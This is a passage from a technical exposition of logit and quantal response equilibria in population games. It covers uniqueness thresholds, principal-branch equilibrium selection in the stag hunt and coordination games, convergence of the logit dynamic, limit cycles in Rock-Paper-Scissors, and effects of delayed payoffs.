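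Earlier conditions had 1 in place of 2 because they used a cruder estimate that let the choice move by up to 1/η times the change in payoffs. Many of them also used the norm of the whole matrix W, including the part that changes all payoffs equally. Wang compared the old and new conditions on random games with 32 strategies, 200 of each kind. In ordinary random games, most of the gain came from the factor of two, and the gain was larger in games with a strong common component in payoffs.

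A non-uniform reference θ does not change the threshold, because it adds η ln θ_i to the payoff of strategy i, which only alters b. With several populations the constant is still 2, and each population's part of the matrix is divided by its own η.

For a particular game the condition can be far from necessary. In the two-road game the norm is 20, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only when η is above 10 minutes, although the game is contractive and has one equilibrium at every η. The norm ignores whether the feedback is positive or negative. When W is symmetric, Wang replaces the norm by the largest eigenvalue of W on vectors that sum to zero. For the two roads this is −20, which rules out a second equilibrium at any η. His proof uses the fact that entropy curves downwards by at least 2 in every such direction. The same fact sharpens the uniqueness argument for contractive games, because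 it makes the sum Σ_i (x_i − w_i)(ln x_i − ln w_i) at least twice the squared distance between x and w. There is then only one equilibrium if, for every two different states,

(x − w)·(F(x) − F(w)) < 2η ‖x − w‖².

The penalty can thus absorb a certain amount of positive feedback, in proportion to η, and a contractive game has none to absorb.

All these results need a choice rule whose response has a limited slope. Zhang constructs a rule with unlimited slope, in which the probability of choosing the better of two strategies is 1/2 plus half the square root of the payoff gap times the precision. Under this rule, the pure coordination game has three equilibria at every positive precision up to one. When the gap is tiny, its square root is much larger than the gap itself, so even very noisy agents can sustain a small majority.

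### The principal branch in a stag hunt

Every game with smooth payoffs has a single logit equilibrium when η is large enough, close to uniform play. One can follow it as η decreases. This path is the principal branch, and it starts in a predictable direction. For large η,

x_i ≈ θ_i [1 + (F_i(θ) − θ·F(θ))/η],

so the strategies that do better than average at the reference gain users first.

The stag hunt is a standard test of where such a path ends. Agents meet in pairs, and each hunts either a stag (strategy A) or a hare (strategy B). A yields 3 if the partner also plays A and 0 otherwise, while B always yields 2. If a share x of the population plays A, the expected payoffs are 3x for A and 2 for B. The Nash equilibria are therefore x = 0, x = 2/3 and x = 1. Everyone is better off at x = 1, where each agent gets 3, than at x = 0, where each gets 2.

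The logit condition is ln(x/(1 − x)) = (3x − 2)/η. It is easier to choose a share and ask which η makes it an equilibrium:

η = (3x − 2)/ln(x/(1 − x)).

No share x of agents on A from 1/2 to 2/3 is an equilibrium for any positive η. If x is below 2/3, B has the higher payoff, so the logit rule puts fewer than half of the agents on A, which contradicts x ≥ 1/2. At x = 2/3 the payoffs tie and the rule puts exactly half on A. The principal branch starts at 1/2 and first moves down, because at an even split A's payoff is 1.5 and B's is 2. It cannot cross the gap between 1/2 and 2/3, so it stays below 1/2. Its limit must therefore be a Nash equilibrium with a share of at most 1/2, and all-B is the only one.

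The expression for η increases with x for x between 0 and 1/2, because ln((1 − x)/x) is less than (1 − 2x)/(2x(1 − x)) there, which makes the derivative positive. Each η therefore has exactly one equilibrium with a minority on A.

The other equilibria have x above 2/3. As x rises from 2/3 to one, the expression for η rises from zero to a maximum of about 0.321 at x ≈ 0.878, then falls back to zero. For η above 0.321, there is no equilibrium with most agents on A. Just below that value there are two such equilibria, and as η falls further, one moves towards all-A and the other towards 2/3.

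| η | Share on A on the principal branch | Shares on A at other equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.471 | none |
| 1 | 0.196 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.815 and 0.938 |
| 0.1 | below 0.0001 | 0.694 and above 0.9999 |

Logit equilibria outside the principal branch commonly come in pairs. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) proves this for almost every noise level of the first player in coordination games between two players with two strategies each.

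For the stag hunt, ‖W‖_T is 1.5, so Wang's condition guarantees a single equilibrium only for η above 0.75. The older constant would require η above 1.5, or above 3 with the norm of the whole matrix. The true threshold, 0.321, is much lower because the logit response is steepest where payoffs tie, at x = 2/3, and there it puts only half of the agents on A. Below η = 0.75 the response curve is steeper than the diagonal at that point, but it is so far below the diagonal that the two do not meet at a higher x until η falls to 0.321. In the pure coordination game, payoffs tie at the even split, where the curve already meets the diagonal, so the general threshold is exact.

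### Which equilibrium the branch selects

McKelvey and Palfrey proposed using the principal branch to choose among Nash equilibria, since in almost every game it leads to exactly one of them. Zhang (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games*, extends this result to a broad class of smooth choice rules. In his thesis, he proves this by showing that, for almost all payoffs, the pairs of precision and equilibrium form smooth curves that never cross or split. The curve that starts at uniform play cannot stop midway, and it cannot return to its start because the equilibrium there is unique, so it must continue to unlimited precision.

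The exceptions to "almost every" include some simple games. Suppose agents from two populations meet and each gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Zhang shows that the branch follows the even split until the noise level η falls to a critical value, 0.5 here, and then forks towards all three Nash equilibria. If the agents come from a single population, the same payoffs make the game contractive and there is no fork. Even without a fork, the branch can bend back, so following it requires raising η for a while before lowering it again. A population whose η only falls would have to jump at such a bend.

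The stag hunt result agrees with John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's older criterion of risk dominance. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if it is, roughly, the safer choice for players who are unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two pure equilibria, it is the one whose strategy does better against an even split. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) shows that, in such games, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if the other strategy's share at the mixed equilibrium is above one half, as A's share of 2/3 is in the stag hunt, or equivalently if it maximises the game's potential. The argument about the gap between 1/2 and 2/3 works for every symmetric coordination game with two strategies, so in a single population the branch always ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

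The even split matters here only because a uniform reference makes it the default. If 70% of agents play A by default, A pays 2.1 at θ, and the path that starts there leads to all-A because no equilibrium lies between shares of 2/3 and 0.7. At any share in that range, A pays more than B, so the KL rule puts more than 70% of agents on A. With two strategies, the path ends at the pure equilibrium that best responses would reach from θ.

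Things are less simple when two populations have different stakes. Suppose that matched agents get (a_1, b_1) if both choose their first strategy, (a_2, b_2) if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. The first equilibrium is risk-dominant if a_1b_1 > a_2b_2. In his thesis, Zhang proves that the branch ends at the first equilibrium if a_1b_1 > a_2b_2 and a_1 + b_1 > a_2 + b_2, and at the second if both inequalities are reversed. If only one is reversed, the branch may end at the equilibrium that is not risk-dominant. He notes that this contradicts a claim in a 2005 paper by Theodore Turocy that the branch always ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

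When (a_1, b_1) = (3, 0.1) and (a_2, b_2) = (1, 0.9), the products are 0.3 and 0.9, so the second equilibrium is risk-dominant, while the sums are 3.1 and 1.9. On the principal branch at η = 0.5, 87% of the first population and 48% of the second play their first strategies. At η = 0.1 these shares are almost 100% and 73%, and the branch ends at the first equilibrium as η falls to 0. Members of the first population have more at stake, so they settle on their first strategy at values of η where members of the second still choose almost at random. When η is low enough for members of the second population to respond sharply to payoffs, their partners are already playing their first strategy.

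Since payoffs and η enter the choice rule only as ratios, a difference in noise has the same effect as a difference in stakes. According to *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, the branch follows the first player's preference if the second player's noise is above a critical level, and goes against that preference if the noise is below it.

*Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2016) gives an exact rule for where the branch ends under a logarithmic penalty, which for two strategies amounts to the reversed KL divergence with a uniform reference. The branch ends at the equilibrium with the larger sum of square roots, √a + √b. In the example the sums are 2.05 and 1.95, so the rule selects the same equilibrium as the logit calculation. Zhang's thesis compares six kinds of noise, including logit, normal and uniform, and finds that the boundary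 between the two outcomes hardly changes from one to another.

Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, study the same games without choosing a formula for the choice rule. They assume only that the rule is regular, is the same for both players, depends on payoff differences and ignores the names of the strategies. For many coordination games, these assumptions alone connect uniform play to a single Nash equilibrium, always the risk-dominant one. In the remaining games, sums and products disagree, and the assumptions allow more than one outcome. The exceptions that Zhang and Hofbauer found are all among these remaining games, so the two results are consistent.

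With three or more strategies, the link to risk dominance no longer holds, even in a single population. In Zhang's example, the payoff matrix has rows (6, 0, 2), (0, 5, 3) and (2, 3, 4). Strategy 1 is the best response whenever at least half of the population uses it, which is a natural extension of risk dominance, and strategy 3 is the best response to an even split. Yet the principal branch ends at strategy 2. As η starts to fall, strategy 3 gains the most users and strategy 1 loses the most. Strategy 2 earns nothing against strategy 1, so it benefits from that decline. It draws level with strategy 3 at η ≈ 1.73, where the shares are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and overtakes it as η falls further.

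Adding a strategy that nobody uses in any Nash equilibrium can also change the outcome. In the coordination game with rows (5, 2) and (1, 4), the branch ends at strategy 1. Zhang adds a third strategy, making the rows (5, 2, 0), (1, 4, 7) and (0, 2, 6). Strategy 2 always earns a higher payoff than the new strategy, but at high noise about a third of the population plays the new one, and against it strategy 2 earns 7 while strategy 1 earns 0. The branch now ends at strategy 2. He proves that in any symmetric two-player game, adding one suitable dominated strategy can make the branch end at any strict symmetric equilibrium, meaning one where every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff.

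Duplicating an option has a similar effect. Hilbe (2011), in *Equilibrium notions and framing effects*, uses a game in which two players earn $1.80 each for coordinating on a high outcome and $0.90 each for a low one. The second player can also take a safe $0.40, which gives the first $1.60 if they chose the low outcome and nothing if they chose the high one. The branch ends at the high outcome if the game lists the safe option once and at the low outcome if it lists it twice. With two copies, the second player takes the safe option more often at high noise, which makes the low outcome more attractive to the first.

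Hilbe proves that if a prediction varies differentiably with payoffs and is unaffected by duplicate strategies, it must sometimes rank a dominated strategy as high as any other. Splitting a strategy's reference weight between its copies still leaves the whole path unchanged. This is consistent with the theorem because the prediction then depends on the reference weights θ as well as on payoffs.

Play at moderate noise can differ greatly from play at the end of the branch. In the punishment game with a fine of 4 instead of 5, Zhang finds that the branch ends where nobody contributes, although about 70% of the first population contribute at η ≈ 0.57 on the same branch. At that noise level, many members of the second population are still willing to punish, because the cost of punishing is small compared with their errors. He estimates that, when contributing and punishing cost the same, the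 branch leads to full contribution if the fine is more than about four times that cost.

### Contractive games with many Nash equilibria

In a contractive game, each η has one regularised equilibrium, so there is only one branch to follow as η goes to zero. If the game has many Nash equilibria, this branch converges to the one closest to θ, as measured by D(x||θ).

Let x be the KL-regularised equilibrium for some η, and let x* be any Nash equilibrium. Since all virtual payoffs are equal at x and the entries of x − x* sum to zero,

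(x − x*)·F(x) = η Σ_i (x_i − x*_i) ln(x_i/θ_i).

Because the game is contractive, the left-hand side is at most (x − x*)·F(x*), and this is at most zero because x* is a Nash equilibrium. The sum on the right is therefore not positive. Splitting its logarithms shows that it equals D(x||θ) + D(x*||x) − D(x*||θ), so

D(x||θ) + D(x*||x) ≤ D(x*||θ).

This holds for every η and every Nash equilibrium x*, so the regularised equilibrium is at least as close to the reference θ as every Nash equilibrium. As η goes to zero, every limit point of the regularised equilibria is a Nash equilibrium, and by continuity its divergence from θ is no larger than that of any other Nash equilibrium. The Nash equilibria of a contractive game form a convex set and the divergence is strictly convex, so only one of them has the smallest divergence, and the whole path converges to it.

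For example, drivers in a road network might first cross one of two identical bridges, a or b, and then use one of two identical tunnels, c or d, with delays that rise with traffic. In a Nash equilibrium, half of the drivers use each bridge and half use each tunnel, but this does not determine how many use each of the four routes. The drivers from bridge a can split between the tunnels in any proportion, as long as the drivers from bridge b balance them.

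Suppose the reference θ puts 0.4 on the route ac and 0.2 on each of ad, bc and bd. Delays add up along a route, so they cancel in the ratio (x_ac x_bd)/(x_ad x_bc), which therefore equals 2 in every regularised equilibrium, as it does in θ. As the regularisation vanishes, the two bridges carry equal traffic, as do the two tunnels, so the limiting shares are 0.293 on ac and bd and 0.207 on ad and bc. Their divergence from θ is 0.035, compared with 0.050 for the Nash equilibrium that splits drivers evenly over the four routes. With a uniform reference, the limit would be that even split.

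The result does not extend to games that are not contractive. In the stag hunt with a uniform reference θ, the Nash equilibrium closest to θ is the mixed one, which puts 2/3 on A. Its divergence from θ is 0.057, compared with 0.693 for either pure equilibrium, but the principal branch ends at all-B.

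## When a population using logit choice reaches equilibrium

A logit equilibrium is a state that reproduces itself under the logit rule, but a population may never reach it. Whether it does depends on when agents revise their strategies and what they respond to. In the standard model, agents revise one at a time, at random moments, in response to current payoffs. Such a population settles at a logit equilibrium from almost every starting point in traffic games and coordination games, but in some versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors it cycles around the equilibrium forever.

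### From individual revisions to a differential equation

Suppose that N agents revise their strategies independently, at random moments that come once per unit of time on average. An agent who revises looks at the current payoffs F(x) and draws a strategy from the smooth choice rule C(F(x)). During a short interval dt, about N dt agents revise. About N x_i dt of them were using strategy i, and about N C_i(F(x)) dt now choose it. Dividing the difference by N dt gives

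dx_i/dt = C_i(F(x)) − x_i.

Hofbauer and Sandholm derive this equation in their 2005 paper and call it the perturbed best response dynamic. When C is the logit rule, it becomes the logit dynamic:

dx_i/dt = exp(F_i(x)/η) / Σ_j exp(F_j(x)/η) − x_i.

The state always moves straight towards the current response, at a speed equal to its distance from that response. Suppose the drivers in the two-road game start evenly split between the roads, with η = 1 minute. By time 1, drivers have revised once on average and 37% have not revised at all, but the share on road A is already within about a tenth of a percentage point of its equilibrium value, 72.6%.

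The equation is exact only for an infinite population, but it approximates a large finite one. Sandholm states that, for any fixed time T and tolerance ε > 0, the probability that the population stays within ε of the equation's solution up to time T approaches one as N grows. This follows from the law of large numbers. When N is large, even a brief interval contains many revisions, each of which moves the state by only 1/N. These revisions all have nearly the same probabilities, so their sum is almost certain to be close to its average.

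With 1,000 drivers, the share on road A fluctuates around 72.6% with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The standard deviation would be 1.4 points if each driver chose road A with a fixed probability of 72.6%. Crowding reduces the fluctuations because when one road happens to get extra drivers, the other becomes faster.

The state stops moving exactly where x = C(F(x)), so the rest points of the logit dynamic are the logit equilibria. For a fixed η, the population can therefore at best reach a state near a Nash equilibrium. If the drivers started at the Nash share of 75%, that share would fall to 72.6%.

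### Contractive games

A common way to prove convergence is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until the state stops moving. For contractive games, Hofbauer and Sandholm use what the population forgoes, at current payoffs, by being at x instead of at its response y = C(F(x)). With a KL penalty, the earlier analysis of a single decision gives this amount directly:

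Λ(x) = η D(x||y).

When drivers split evenly between the two roads, the average delay is 25 minutes. If the delays stayed at 20 and 30 minutes, the KL-regularised best response would have a delay of 20 minutes plus a penalty of 0.69, so Λ is 25 − 20.69 = 4.31 minutes.

Let v = y − x be the direction of motion, and let DF(x) be the matrix of payoff derivatives ∂F_i/∂x_j. Differentiating Λ along a path gives

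dΛ/dt = v·DF(x)v − η[D(x||y) + D(y||x)].

The term v·DF(x)v is positive if the strategies that are gaining users are also gaining payoff relative to the others. This never happens in a contractive game, and the bracket is positive unless x equals y, so Λ falls until the population reaches the game's only logit equilibrium. Because η D(x||y) equals Λ, Λ shrinks by a factor of at least e ≈ 2.72 in every unit of time, however small η is.

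Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem covers every smooth choice rule that comes from payoff shocks with a positive density, with the KL term replaced by the penalty corresponding to that rule. The argument also holds for a non-uniform reference θ, because θ does not affect DF(x).

Λ can also fall when there is some positive feedback. The bracket is at least 2‖v‖², so it is enough that v·DF(x)v is below 2η‖v‖² in every direction v at every state x. The penalty offsets the same amount of feedback in the uniqueness argument.

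For two populations that meet at random, this result covers only games equivalent to zero-sum games. *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* (Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2004) extends it to games that become zero-sum when each population's payoffs are rescaled separately. The proof adds the two populations' gaps, weighted so that the terms describing how each population's movement affects the other cancel. The weighted sum therefore falls, and every path leads to the one perturbed equilibrium.

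The matching pennies game with unequal stakes is of this kind. Multiplying Column's payoffs by 2.5 and adding constants that affect nobody's choice makes the game zero-sum. Every path therefore converges to its logit equilibrium at every η. The paths spiral inward, and a smaller η makes the spiral turn faster but not shrink faster.

Hofbauer and Hopkins also prove a converse. If a two-population game is not a rescaled zero-sum game, any mixed equilibrium it has is unstable under some choice of penalty, though not necessarily under the logit rule's.

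The same Lyapunov function can help when payoffs follow their own dynamics. *Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics* (Park, Certorio and colleagues, 2024) studies people who choose how cautious to be during an epidemic while a planner adjusts the rewards for caution. It combines the function with a measure of how far the epidemic is from its target to prove convergence and put an upper limit on the peak of infections.

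### Potential games and supermodular games

In a potential game, the regularised potential f(x) − η D(x||θ) rises along every path, because the population always moves towards strategies whose virtual payoffs are higher on balance. The rate of increase is

η[D(x||y) + D(y||x)],

the same expression that made Λ fall in contractive games. The population climbs until it reaches a logit equilibrium. If there are several, the starting point decides which one. In the coordination game F(x) = (x_1, 2x_2) with η = 0.2, a population with more than 73.5% on strategy 1 ends up with about 99% on it. A population with less than 73.5% ends up almost entirely on strategy 2, and the equilibrium at 73.5% itself repels every nearby state.

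In a supermodular game, strategies can be ordered, such as low, medium and high effort. When some agents move up one step, the difference in payoff between each strategy and the one below it must not fall. For example, if two partners' output depends on the lower of their efforts, working harder raises output only if the partner also works hard, so each person's effort makes the other's more worthwhile.

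Suppose two populations play such a game, and the first starts with a higher distribution of effort, meaning that at least as many of its agents as of the second's are above any given level. Payoffs in the first population then favour high effort more, so its revising agents also choose higher levels. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that this ordering persists at all later times, provided that the dependence between strategies links all of them.

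Because of this ordering, a population that starts with everyone on the lowest level can only move up, and one that starts with everyone on the highest can only move down, so both converge. If the game has a single equilibrium, both reach it, and so does any other population, because it stays between them. With several equilibria, the population still converges to one from almost every starting state. The proof applies only to choice rules that come from payoff shocks, as logit does, so it does not cover every penalty.

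### Low noise, high noise and drivers who differ

Many games belong to none of these classes, but *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games* (Cianfanelli and Como, 2023) proves two results for all population games. If η is small enough, every strict Nash equilibrium, one where any deviation lowers the payoff, has a stable logit equilibrium near it. If η is large enough, the game has a single logit equilibrium that attracts all paths.

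Both results hold because the logit response barely changes with the state. Near a strict equilibrium, a small change in the state does not alter which strategy is clearly best, and the resulting change in the response vanishes exponentially as η falls. When η is very large, the response is close to uniform play at every state. In both cases, dx/dt is approximately a fixed target minus x, so the population moves to the target. A game with two strict equilibria therefore has at least two stable states at low noise and only one at high noise, so the number of stable states must change at some intermediate η.

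For games with payoffs linear in the shares, Wang's condition for a unique logit equilibrium also guarantees convergence. The contraction that rules out a second equilibrium makes any two populations that start in different states keep approaching each other. If one starts at the equilibrium, it stays there, so the other converges to it.

Cianfanelli and Como also find a new class of games in which the population converges at every η. In these games, drivers pass through a series of stages, such as a bridge and then a tunnel, and choose one of several parallel links at each. Different groups of drivers may value time differently or pay different tolls, and a truck may add more congestion than a car. Such a game generally has no potential and need not be contractive.

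The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single stage and two traffic patterns that differ in the load on one link. Fewer revising drivers choose that link in the pattern where it carries more traffic, and those who avoid it spread over the other links. This narrows the gap between the patterns on that link and adds at most the same amount to the gaps on the others, so it does not increase the sum of absolute differences across links. The ordinary effect of revision then shrinks this sum by a factor of at least e per unit of time. Two patterns that differ on several links approach each other at least as fast. With several stages, the same argument applies to each one, because a logit driver's choice of tunnel does not depend on the choice of bridge when delays add up.

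### A cycle in Rock-Paper-Scissors

Let a win in Rock-Paper-Scissors have payoff w, a loss −l and a tie 0. With the strategies in the order rock, paper, scissors, the payoff matrix A has rows (0, −l, w), (w, 0, −l) and (−l, w, 0). The even split across the three strategies is the unique Nash equilibrium and a logit equilibrium for every η.

It is also the only logit equilibrium. Suppose rock is the most common strategy in some other state. If paper is at least as common as scissors, paper earns more than rock, but in a logit equilibrium rock would have to earn at least as much as paper. If scissors is more common than paper, paper earns more than scissors, but scissors would have to earn more than paper. By symmetry, the same argument applies if paper or scissors is the most common.

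To see whether the equilibrium is stable, write the state as x = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) + z, where the entries of z are small and sum to zero. Payoffs change by Az, whose entries also sum to zero because every column of A has the same sum. At uniform play, the derivative of the logit rule multiplies such a payoff change by 1/(3η). The logit dynamic near the equilibrium is therefore

dz/dt = Az/(3η) − z.

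The squared distance from the equilibrium is ‖z‖² = z·z, and its rate of change is 2z·Az/(3η) − 2‖z‖². In z·Az, each pair of different strategies contributes (w − l)z_i z_j. Because the entries of z sum to zero, the products z_i z_j over the three pairs add up to −‖z‖²/2, so z·Az = (l − w)‖z‖²/2. Hence

d‖z‖²/dt = 2[(l − w)/(6η) − 1] ‖z‖².

The distance from equilibrium shrinks if η exceeds (l − w)/6 and grows if η is smaller. When the gain from a win is at least as large as the penalty for a loss (w ≥ l), the equilibrium is stable at every η, as expected in a contractive game. The table shows what happens to a small deviation when l = 2 and w = 1, where the threshold is 1/6.

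| η | Growth rate of the distance | Time for one turn around the equilibrium | Distance after one turn, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.67 | 3.63 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | −0.33 | 1.81 | 0.55 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 1.21 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 1.62 |
| 0.05 | 2.33 | 0.36 | 2.33 |

The population turns around the centre because an excess of rock makes paper attractive, an excess of paper makes scissors attractive, and an excess of scissors makes rock attractive. Revision pulls the population back towards the centre at a rate of 1, whatever η is. The payoffs push it outwards at a rate of (l − w)/(6η), which grows as agents become more responsive.

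The calculation is valid only near the equilibrium, but two other arguments cover other states for most values of η. The direction of motion v satisfies v·Av = (l − w)‖v‖²/2, which is less than 2η‖v‖² when η > (l − w)/4. Λ then decreases everywhere, so with l = 2 and w = 1 every path leads to the even split if η > 1/4. For η between 1/6 and 1/4, the two arguments show only that the population returns from nearby states.

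Below 1/6, the only rest point is repelling, so the population never settles unless it starts there. The shares sum to one, so the state has two degrees of freedom, and the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem then implies that every other path approaches a closed cycle.

As η approaches zero, the cycle approaches a triangle. One corner has 4/7 of the population on rock, 1/7 on paper and 2/7 on scissors, and the other two follow by symmetry. From that corner, revising agents choose paper until its share has risen to 4/7, then scissors, then rock. Each side takes ln 2 units of time, so a lap takes about 2.08. Each strategy's share averages exactly one third over a lap, so data on average shares alone would match the Nash equilibrium, although the population never comes near it.

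Hommes and Ochea (2012), in *Multiple Equilibria and Limit Cycles in Evolutionary Games with Logit Dynamics*, show that stable cycles are a regular feature of the logit dynamic with three strategies. These cycles arise through a Hopf bifurcation, in which an equilibrium changes from attracting to repelling as a parameter varies and a cycle forms around it. Stable cycles cannot arise this way in a three-strategy game under the replicator dynamic. An earlier working paper, *Multiple Steady States, Limit Cycles and Chaotic Attractors in Evolutionary Games*, finds chaotic motion in a four-strategy game under a weighted version of the logit dynamic.

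Cianfanelli and Como simulate a variant in which a win gives 1, a loss gives −1 and a tie gives 2. Everyone playing the same strategy is then a strict equilibrium, so the game has three strict equilibria. The tie payoff adds 2‖z‖² to z·Az, and the even split is stable only if η exceeds 2/3. Consistent with this threshold, the simulated population converges to the even split at η = 1 and cycles at η = 0.5. At η = 0.2 it settles near one of the three strict equilibria, depending on where it starts.

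### Everyone replying at once

When agents revise at random moments, the population adjusts gradually. If all agents instead revise together each day, in response to the previous day's payoffs, the state jumps from x to C(F(x)). The logit equilibria are still the fixed points, but the population can overshoot them.

In the two-road game with η = 1, a population that starts at an even split swings between the roads almost as completely as a population of exact maximisers. Near the equilibrium, each additional percentage point of drivers on road A lowers road A's share the next day by 40x_A x_B/η points. The population settles only if this number is below one, which requires η to be above about 9.35 minutes, whereas with gradual revision it settles for any positive η.

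Partial adjustment is an intermediate case. When η = 1 and a random fraction α of drivers reconsiders each morning, the population settles near the equilibrium as long as α is below about 22%. This threshold is lower for smaller η. Similarly, in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, with w = l = 1, gradual revision leads to the even split at every η, but simultaneous replies do so only if η is above 0.58.

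Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, uses this instability to predict how precise people's choices will become. People can estimate payoffs more accurately with experience, but only while the behaviour of others is steady. Compte therefore starts from uniform play at zero precision and raises precision in small steps, letting everyone reply repeatedly at each step until play settles. The prediction is the equilibrium at the highest precision where play still settles, so there is no free noise parameter to estimate. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number does not change the prediction.

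For the two roads, this procedure would stop at η ≈ 9.35, with 62.8% of drivers on road A even though it would be almost 5 minutes faster than road B. In matching pennies with unequal stakes, it would stop at η ≈ 0.66, with shares of 0.73 on U and 0.33 on L. These predictions depend heavily on the assumption that everyone replies at once. If people revise gradually, both games converge at every η, so the procedure would continue to the Nash equilibrium. Compte acknowledges that more gradual adjustment would raise the limiting precision and bring predictions closer to Nash equilibrium. This limit on precision is more convincing for a few players who react quickly to one another than for a large population in which people revise at different times.

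### Responding to the average of past play

In stochastic fictitious play, a small group of players meets repeatedly, and each player responds smoothly to how frequently the others have used each strategy so far. The observation in round t changes these frequencies by only about 1/t, so the steps become smaller and their randomness averages out. In the long run the frequencies follow the perturbed best response dynamic, but more and more slowly, because one unit of the dynamic's time passes only when the number of rounds has grown by a factor of e.

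Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) prove that the process converges in zero-sum games, potential games, certain supermodular games and games with an interior evolutionarily stable state. Such a state is a fully mixed equilibrium that earns more than any nearby mixture when the population plays that nearby mixture. Because the choice rule is smooth, the players' choice probabilities converge along with the averages. Under exact best responses, the averages can approach a mixed equilibrium while the players keep switching between pure strategies.

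The process does not converge in some games, such as a three-player version of matching pennies. If the average follows a cycle like the triangle in Rock-Paper-Scissors, with a period of 3 ln 2, each lap multiplies the number of rounds played by eight. A lap that starts at round 100 ends at round 800, and the next ends at round 6,400. In a laboratory session of a hundred rounds, such a cycle could easily look like a slow drift.

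### The very long run in a finite population

The approximation by a differential equation holds up to any fixed time, but not forever. The logit rule gives every strategy a positive probability, so a finite population will eventually visit every state, including those far from any equilibrium. The fraction of time it spends in each state is still predictable. Sandholm calculates these fractions, which form the stationary distribution and do not depend on where the population starts.

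With two strategies, the population moves one agent at a time along a line. In the long run, moves from k to k + 1 users of strategy 1 must be as frequent as moves back. Moves up need one of the N − k other agents to revise and choose strategy 1, and moves down need one of the k + 1 users to revise and choose strategy 2. Under the logit rule, the ratio of the two choice probabilities is about exp((F_1 − F_2)/η). Multiplying these ratios along the line adds up the payoff gaps, which gives the potential f, and the numbers of available agents, which give the entropy H. For large N, the weight of state x is therefore roughly proportional to

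exp(N[f(x) + ηH(x)]/η).

The expression in square brackets is the regularised potential with a uniform reference, up to a constant. The differential equation can lead the population to any local peak of this potential, but in the long run the population spends nearly all its time near the highest peak, and more so the larger N is.

Sandholm's example is the stag hunt with 100 agents and η = 0.25. The logit dynamic has stable rest points with 0.03% and 97.6% of agents hunting stag, and an unstable one at 76.5%. The stationary distribution puts nearly all its weight on states where 99 or 100 agents hunt hare.

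One peak is much harder to leave than the other. By the formula above, a population that starts near 97.6% takes on the order of 100,000 units of time to move past 76.5% by chance, which is two or three centuries if each agent revises once a day. Returning from the other peak takes more than 10^80 units of time. These waiting times grow exponentially with the number of agents, so for a large population the differential equation is the better guide to what an observer would see.

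The selected equilibrium also depends on how agents make mistakes. In Sandholm's variant of the stag hunt, hunting stag has a payoff of 7x² when a share x of the population does so, while hunting hare still has a payoff of 2. The payoffs are equal when about 53% hunt stag, so hare is the best response over a slightly wider range of states than stag. If revising agents choose the best response 90% of the time and otherwise pick at random, almost everyone hunts hare in the long run. The chance of a mistake does not depend on the payoff lost, so only the width of the range matters.

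Under the logit rule with η = 0.25, almost everyone hunts stag instead. Stag's payoff advantage reaches 5 when everyone hunts it, while hare's is never more than 2, so the mistakes needed to abandon stag are much rarer than those needed to abandon hare. The principal branch, however, ends with everyone hunting hare, because at an even split hare's payoff is 2 and stag's is 1.75. In the ordinary stag hunt, where payoffs are linear, all three methods select hare.

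When there are several equilibria, the population's long-run behaviour depends on whether time or the population size N goes to infinity first. If N does, the population stays near the equilibrium to which the differential equation leads it. If time does, the population spends almost all its time at a single equilibrium. The order doesn't matter in contractive games, which have only one equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that in potential games with finitely many equilibria, the stationary distribution concentrates on the stable ones as N grows.

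The order in which N goes to infinity and the noise level η goes to zero can also matter. Sandholm proves that for logit choice between two strategies, both orders select the same states. The order does matter in his example of agents who imitate others with probabilities that rise with payoffs and, very rarely, pick a strategy regardless of payoffs. The only Nash equilibrium of the game in that example has two thirds of the population on strategy 1.

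The population ends up near this equilibrium if it becomes large before random changes become rare, and with everyone on strategy 1 if the order is reversed. With 100 agents, the state where everyone uses strategy 1 has less than 5% of the weight when the rate of random changes is 10⁻⁵, and 83% when the rate is 10⁻⁷. Imitators in that state have nobody else to copy, so only a random change can move them out of it. Logit agents also respond to the payoffs of unused strategies, so they leave such a state at once. Sandholm considers the large-population limit more relevant to economic settings, where random changes of strategy are seldom that rare.

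## Reaching exact Nash equilibrium by moving the reference distribution

The convergence results for logit choice assume that agents respond to current payoffs. In practice, payoff information often arrives late, for example because a traffic authority needs time to collect and publish travel times. Park and Leonard show that, with late payoffs, logit choice oscillates when η is small, and that an η large enough to stop the oscillation leads to a logit equilibrium that can be far from the Nash equilibrium. To fix this, they keep η large and move the reference distribution θ.

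### Late payoffs

Suppose the drivers in the two-road game revise once a day on average, but respond to the delays of exactly one day earlier. If too many drivers have moved to road A, others keep joining them for another day, because the published figures still show it as the faster road. Close to the logit equilibrium, the deviation u of road A's share follows

du(t)/dt = −u(t) − k u(t − 1), with k = 40x_A x_B/η.

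The deviation dies out only if k is below about 2.26, which requires η to be above about 3.9 minutes. At that η, 67.8% of drivers take road A in equilibrium, and road A is 2.9 minutes faster than road B. Longer delays require a larger η, up to the 9.35 minutes needed when everyone replies at once.

Park and Leonard simulate the dilemma in two games. One is their congestion game with two groups of drivers, whose Nash shares are (4/9, 1/9, 4/9) in both groups. Payoffs arrive late by one time unit, the average time between an agent's revisions. Under the logit rule with η = 0.1, the shares keep oscillating around the Nash equilibrium. With η = 4.5, every trajectory settles at the same state, the logit equilibrium. Solving for it gives shares of about (0.344, 0.311, 0.344), so nearly a third of each group takes the middle route, compared with a ninth at the Nash equilibrium.

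The other game is Rock-Paper-Scissors between a population of defenders and a population of attackers. Rock beats scissors for a payoff of 1, paper beats rock for 0.5 and scissors beats paper for 0.1, and the loser loses what the winner gains. At Nash equilibrium, the shares of rock, paper and scissors are (1/16, 10/16, 5/16) in both populations.

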